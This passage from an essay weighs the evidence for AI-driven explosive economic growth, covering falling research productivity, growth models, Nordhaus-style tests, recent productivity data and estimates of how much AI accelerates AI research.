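In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, so each researcher contributed less and less to that growth. In an earlier working paper (2017), they estimated that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year.

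This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's second model. If φ and λ were both 1, an 18-fold rise in effort would have made density grow 18 times as fast, and it would now double about every six weeks.

The first model also does badly. If λ is 1, the figures for chips imply that φ is about 0.8. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, density would have risen about a thousandfold over the next 43 years instead of about 3 millionfold, and by the end it would have been doubling only every eight years.

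Research productivity in raising yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat has fallen about 5 percent a year. At that rate, researchers must double their effort every 14 years just to keep yields growing at the same pace. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease, which is consistent with the long fall in new drugs per dollar. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied.

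Falling productivity within each field would matter less if people kept inventing new fields, as they did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole American economy, where the benefits of new fields should appear in total factor productivity. They measured research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold. The measure is crude because the investment includes music and films as well as science, but no plausible correction would remove a decline that large.

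The blog Nintil objects that the result for chips depends on which companies are included. Research productivity falls much faster when Intel is included, so Intel may have become worse at research without ideas becoming harder to find. However, the headline figure is near the middle of the estimates for different groups of companies, and research productivity has also fallen well outside the chip industry.

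The same evidence counts less against the idea that automated research would accelerate. Chip density grew 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 6.8 percent, so each 1 percent increase in effort came with an increase of about 5 percent in density. For growth to sustain itself, effort would have to rise only a fifth as fast as density. In the past, companies increased effort by hiring more people, and nobody knows how much of that increase better chips could have supplied by themselves.

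The return is much lower for the economy as a whole. If total factor productivity grew 1.5 to 2 percent a year while research effort grew 4.3 percent, the return was about 0.4. For growth to accelerate through automated research alone, research effort would have to rise at least two and a half times as fast as technology.

### The case for explosive growth

World population once grew hyperbolically. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since the year 1 closely followed a formula that reaches infinity in November 2026. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, gives a simplified version:

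population in millions = 215,000 / (2027 − year)

This formula gives about 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the actual number, but 31 billion for 2020, about four times too many. Korotayev also found that a list of evolutionary and historical milestones like Kurzweil's fits a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. He does not expect the singularity this implies, and says the acceleration lasted only until the early 1970s. He also acknowledges that the choice of milestones is open to doubt.

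In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer explained the population pattern with a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and more food supported more people. Research effort therefore rose with technology, and growth could accelerate even with φ below 1. The loop broke when richer parents began having fewer children.

AI could restore it, because companies can use extra income to build more machines that do the work of people. Tom Davidson made this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He considered explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing more than 30 percent a year, plausible this century if AI could replace people in nearly all work.

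Suppose that machines do all the work, that each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and that their owners reinvest 40 percent of that output. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines and output both grow 20 percent a year without any new technology. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth doubles to 40 percent. In this economy every improvement in technology raises the growth rate, so growth can accelerate even if φ is far below zero. The low return to research in the American economy therefore doesn't refute Davidson's argument, because his feedback loop includes building machines as well as inventing them.

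Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Besides the feedback loop, they stressed that a workforce of machines could expand very quickly, and that automating many jobs within a few years would cause a large one-time rise in output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. Explosive growth seemed plausible to them if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

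### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the main reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Production across the economy involves many interdependent tasks, so essential tasks that improve slowly limit output. Drug development has the same kind of bottleneck, since clinical trials would take just as long even if discovery were instant.

How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. As an input gets cheaper, producers spend a growing share of their budget on it if the elasticity is above 1, but a shrinking share if it is below 1, in which case further improvements to that input eventually stop mattering.

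The table applies this to premise one. Computing starts at 10 percent of all costs, and computing power grows a thousandfold per decade while every other input stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Average growth in the third decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 7% a year |
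| 1.25 | 3.7 times | 95 times | about 19,000 times | 70% a year |

The same thousandfold growth in computing power adds 11 percent to output in the first row and produces explosive growth in the last, so the growth of computing power alone isn't enough to predict how fast the economy will grow. The later figures aren't forecasts, because a real elasticity is unlikely to stay constant while computing power grows a billionfold.

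Believers in explosive growth can answer that if machines could do everything people can, no human weak link would remain. Partial automation could also bring very fast growth for a while. If machines took over nine tenths of the work and made it almost free, output could rise as much as tenfold. A tenfold rise within ten years would mean average growth of 26 percent a year, just below Davidson's threshold. The argument then depends on how soon AI and robots can do the remaining tasks.

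### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of such an acceleration in American data. He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year. In his simulation, machines improve 10 percent a year, labour stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth rises slowly at first, then sharply after about 70 years. Capital's share of income rises well before that, so the data should contain some warning.

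| Test | Result | When growth would pass 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Ambiguous | – |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No | – |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes | around 2100 |
| Is capital rising faster and faster relative to output? | No | – |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes | more than 100 years away |
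| Is there hidden productivity growth outside the computer industries? | No | – |

The elasticity matters most, but it is close to 1, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it is above or below 1. Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent, the level at which growth takes off in the simulation, in about 2100.

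Nordhaus also found, using data on 89 types of spending since 1929, that consumers spent a slightly smaller share of their money over time on the goods that were getting cheaper fastest. This shift slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If the share had grown instead, those goods would have come to dominate the economy and raised average growth.

He concluded that the singularity was "not near". That is a fair reading of data up to 2014, but the dates in the table depend on slow trends continuing in a straight line. The feedback that Davidson describes would begin only once machines could replace most workers, so the older data could not show it.

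The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's exercise with 12 indicators. It keeps three of his tests and drops the others, partly because some are hard to measure. Unlike Nordhaus, the lab expects the ratio of capital to output to fall eventually, because each machine would produce more.

| Evidence of transformation on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
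|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The two strong results are weaker than they look because the lab compares recent readings with each indicator's 2010 level, so an upward trend that merely continues will count as evidence. Both indicators were rising long before the current AI boom. The three measures of growth itself, which should matter most for premise four, showed no break in trend.

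### Recent productivity growth

Kurzweil acknowledged this problem in his 2024 book, which is quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. He wrote that productivity growth "as traditionally measured has actually slowed since the internet revolution". He called this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade.

Some economists think the slowdown has ended. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw a "productivity revival" in the American figures for 2025. It also quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who argued that rising output and falling employment in the information and communication industries implied a large contribution from AI.

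The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 lower, at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average of 2 percent. It noted that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so a gap of that size is not unusual. It also cited an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that investment in data centres and similar equipment accounted for about nine tenths of American growth in early 2025.

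Spending on data centres raises output whether or not they later make anyone more productive. Strong growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence for premise four, and in July the Stanford lab itself found no break in labour productivity. A real revival would probably not be visible yet, because one or two good years are within the normal range. Even if productivity growth doubled from 1.5 to 3 percent, that would fall far short of a tenfold rise in the growth of world output.

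### How much AI speeds up AI research

A feedback loop should appear first in AI research, since developers can use each model to help build the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, estimates the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers. If the product is above 1, progress would accelerate even without more staff or chips.

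1. **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI algorithms tripled each year, and so, roughly, did the staff and experimental computing that went into improving them. The return is therefore about 1, below the figure for chips and above the figure for the whole economy.
2. **The extra research effort that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings.** There is almost no direct evidence on this.
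3. **The capability that better algorithms bring.** Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5). At the recent pace of 14 points a year, better AI would have to multiply research productivity by about seven every year.

To see how close developers are, the co-authors used a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit for engineers was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6.

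Even this figure is probably too high. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and when staff work faster, total research effort rises by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

Whether the loop strength is 0.6 or slightly above 1 makes a large difference. Suppose algorithms improve a hundredfold while staff and chips stay fixed, and λ equals 1. Progress would slow to about a sixth of its original rate if the loop strength were 0.6, but would speed up to two and a half times the original rate if it were 1.2.

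The loop seems to be getting stronger. In a comparison of decisions about how to continue research projects, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI values AI's help, though the initial share may have been very small.

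Measures of finished work show much smaller gains. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Weak links would produce this pattern, since someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

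Experiments are a similar weak link for AI developers. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If programmers write code four times as fast but wait just as long for an available chip to test it on, research speeds up much less than fourfold.

Some gains will also run out. If a program uses half of a chip's potential speed, better use of the chip can at most double the program's speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore suggests that AI could cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part of the work that AI can't improve. It also considers a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly improves at mathematics, software and refining its own algorithms while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

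### Why forecasters differ

Current forecasts range from almost no effect to an AI that builds its successor within two or three years, though they are about different things. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study of August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that the combined growth of training compute and software efficiency would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Both forecasts are about AI research rather than the economy.

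Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, inferred economic growth from technology companies' investment. The five largest American companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest roughly twice as much in 2026, which would risk bankruptcy unless their profits grew to match. In the model fitted to this spending, a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, and long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, with a wide range of outcomes. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than a quarter of Davidson's threshold. The estimate also assumes that the companies' expectations are reasonable, and companies have overinvested in new technologies before.

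Business executives expect much less. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 of them, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

Most of this disagreement is about how *S* responds to *A* rather than about φ. Economists on both sides accept that ideas become harder to find when the number of researchers stays fixed. Those who expect an explosion think AI will soon supply research effort of every kind, including judgement about which experiments to run. Sceptics think people, experiments or data will remain scarce, so better AI will add less and less to total research effort.

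A second disagreement is about the rest of the economy. Faster economic growth would require machines to replace people in physical and personal work as well as in research. Erdil considers explosive growth plausible once AI can broadly replace workers, but he estimates that automating remote jobs will take 40 years, which puts broad replacement decades away.
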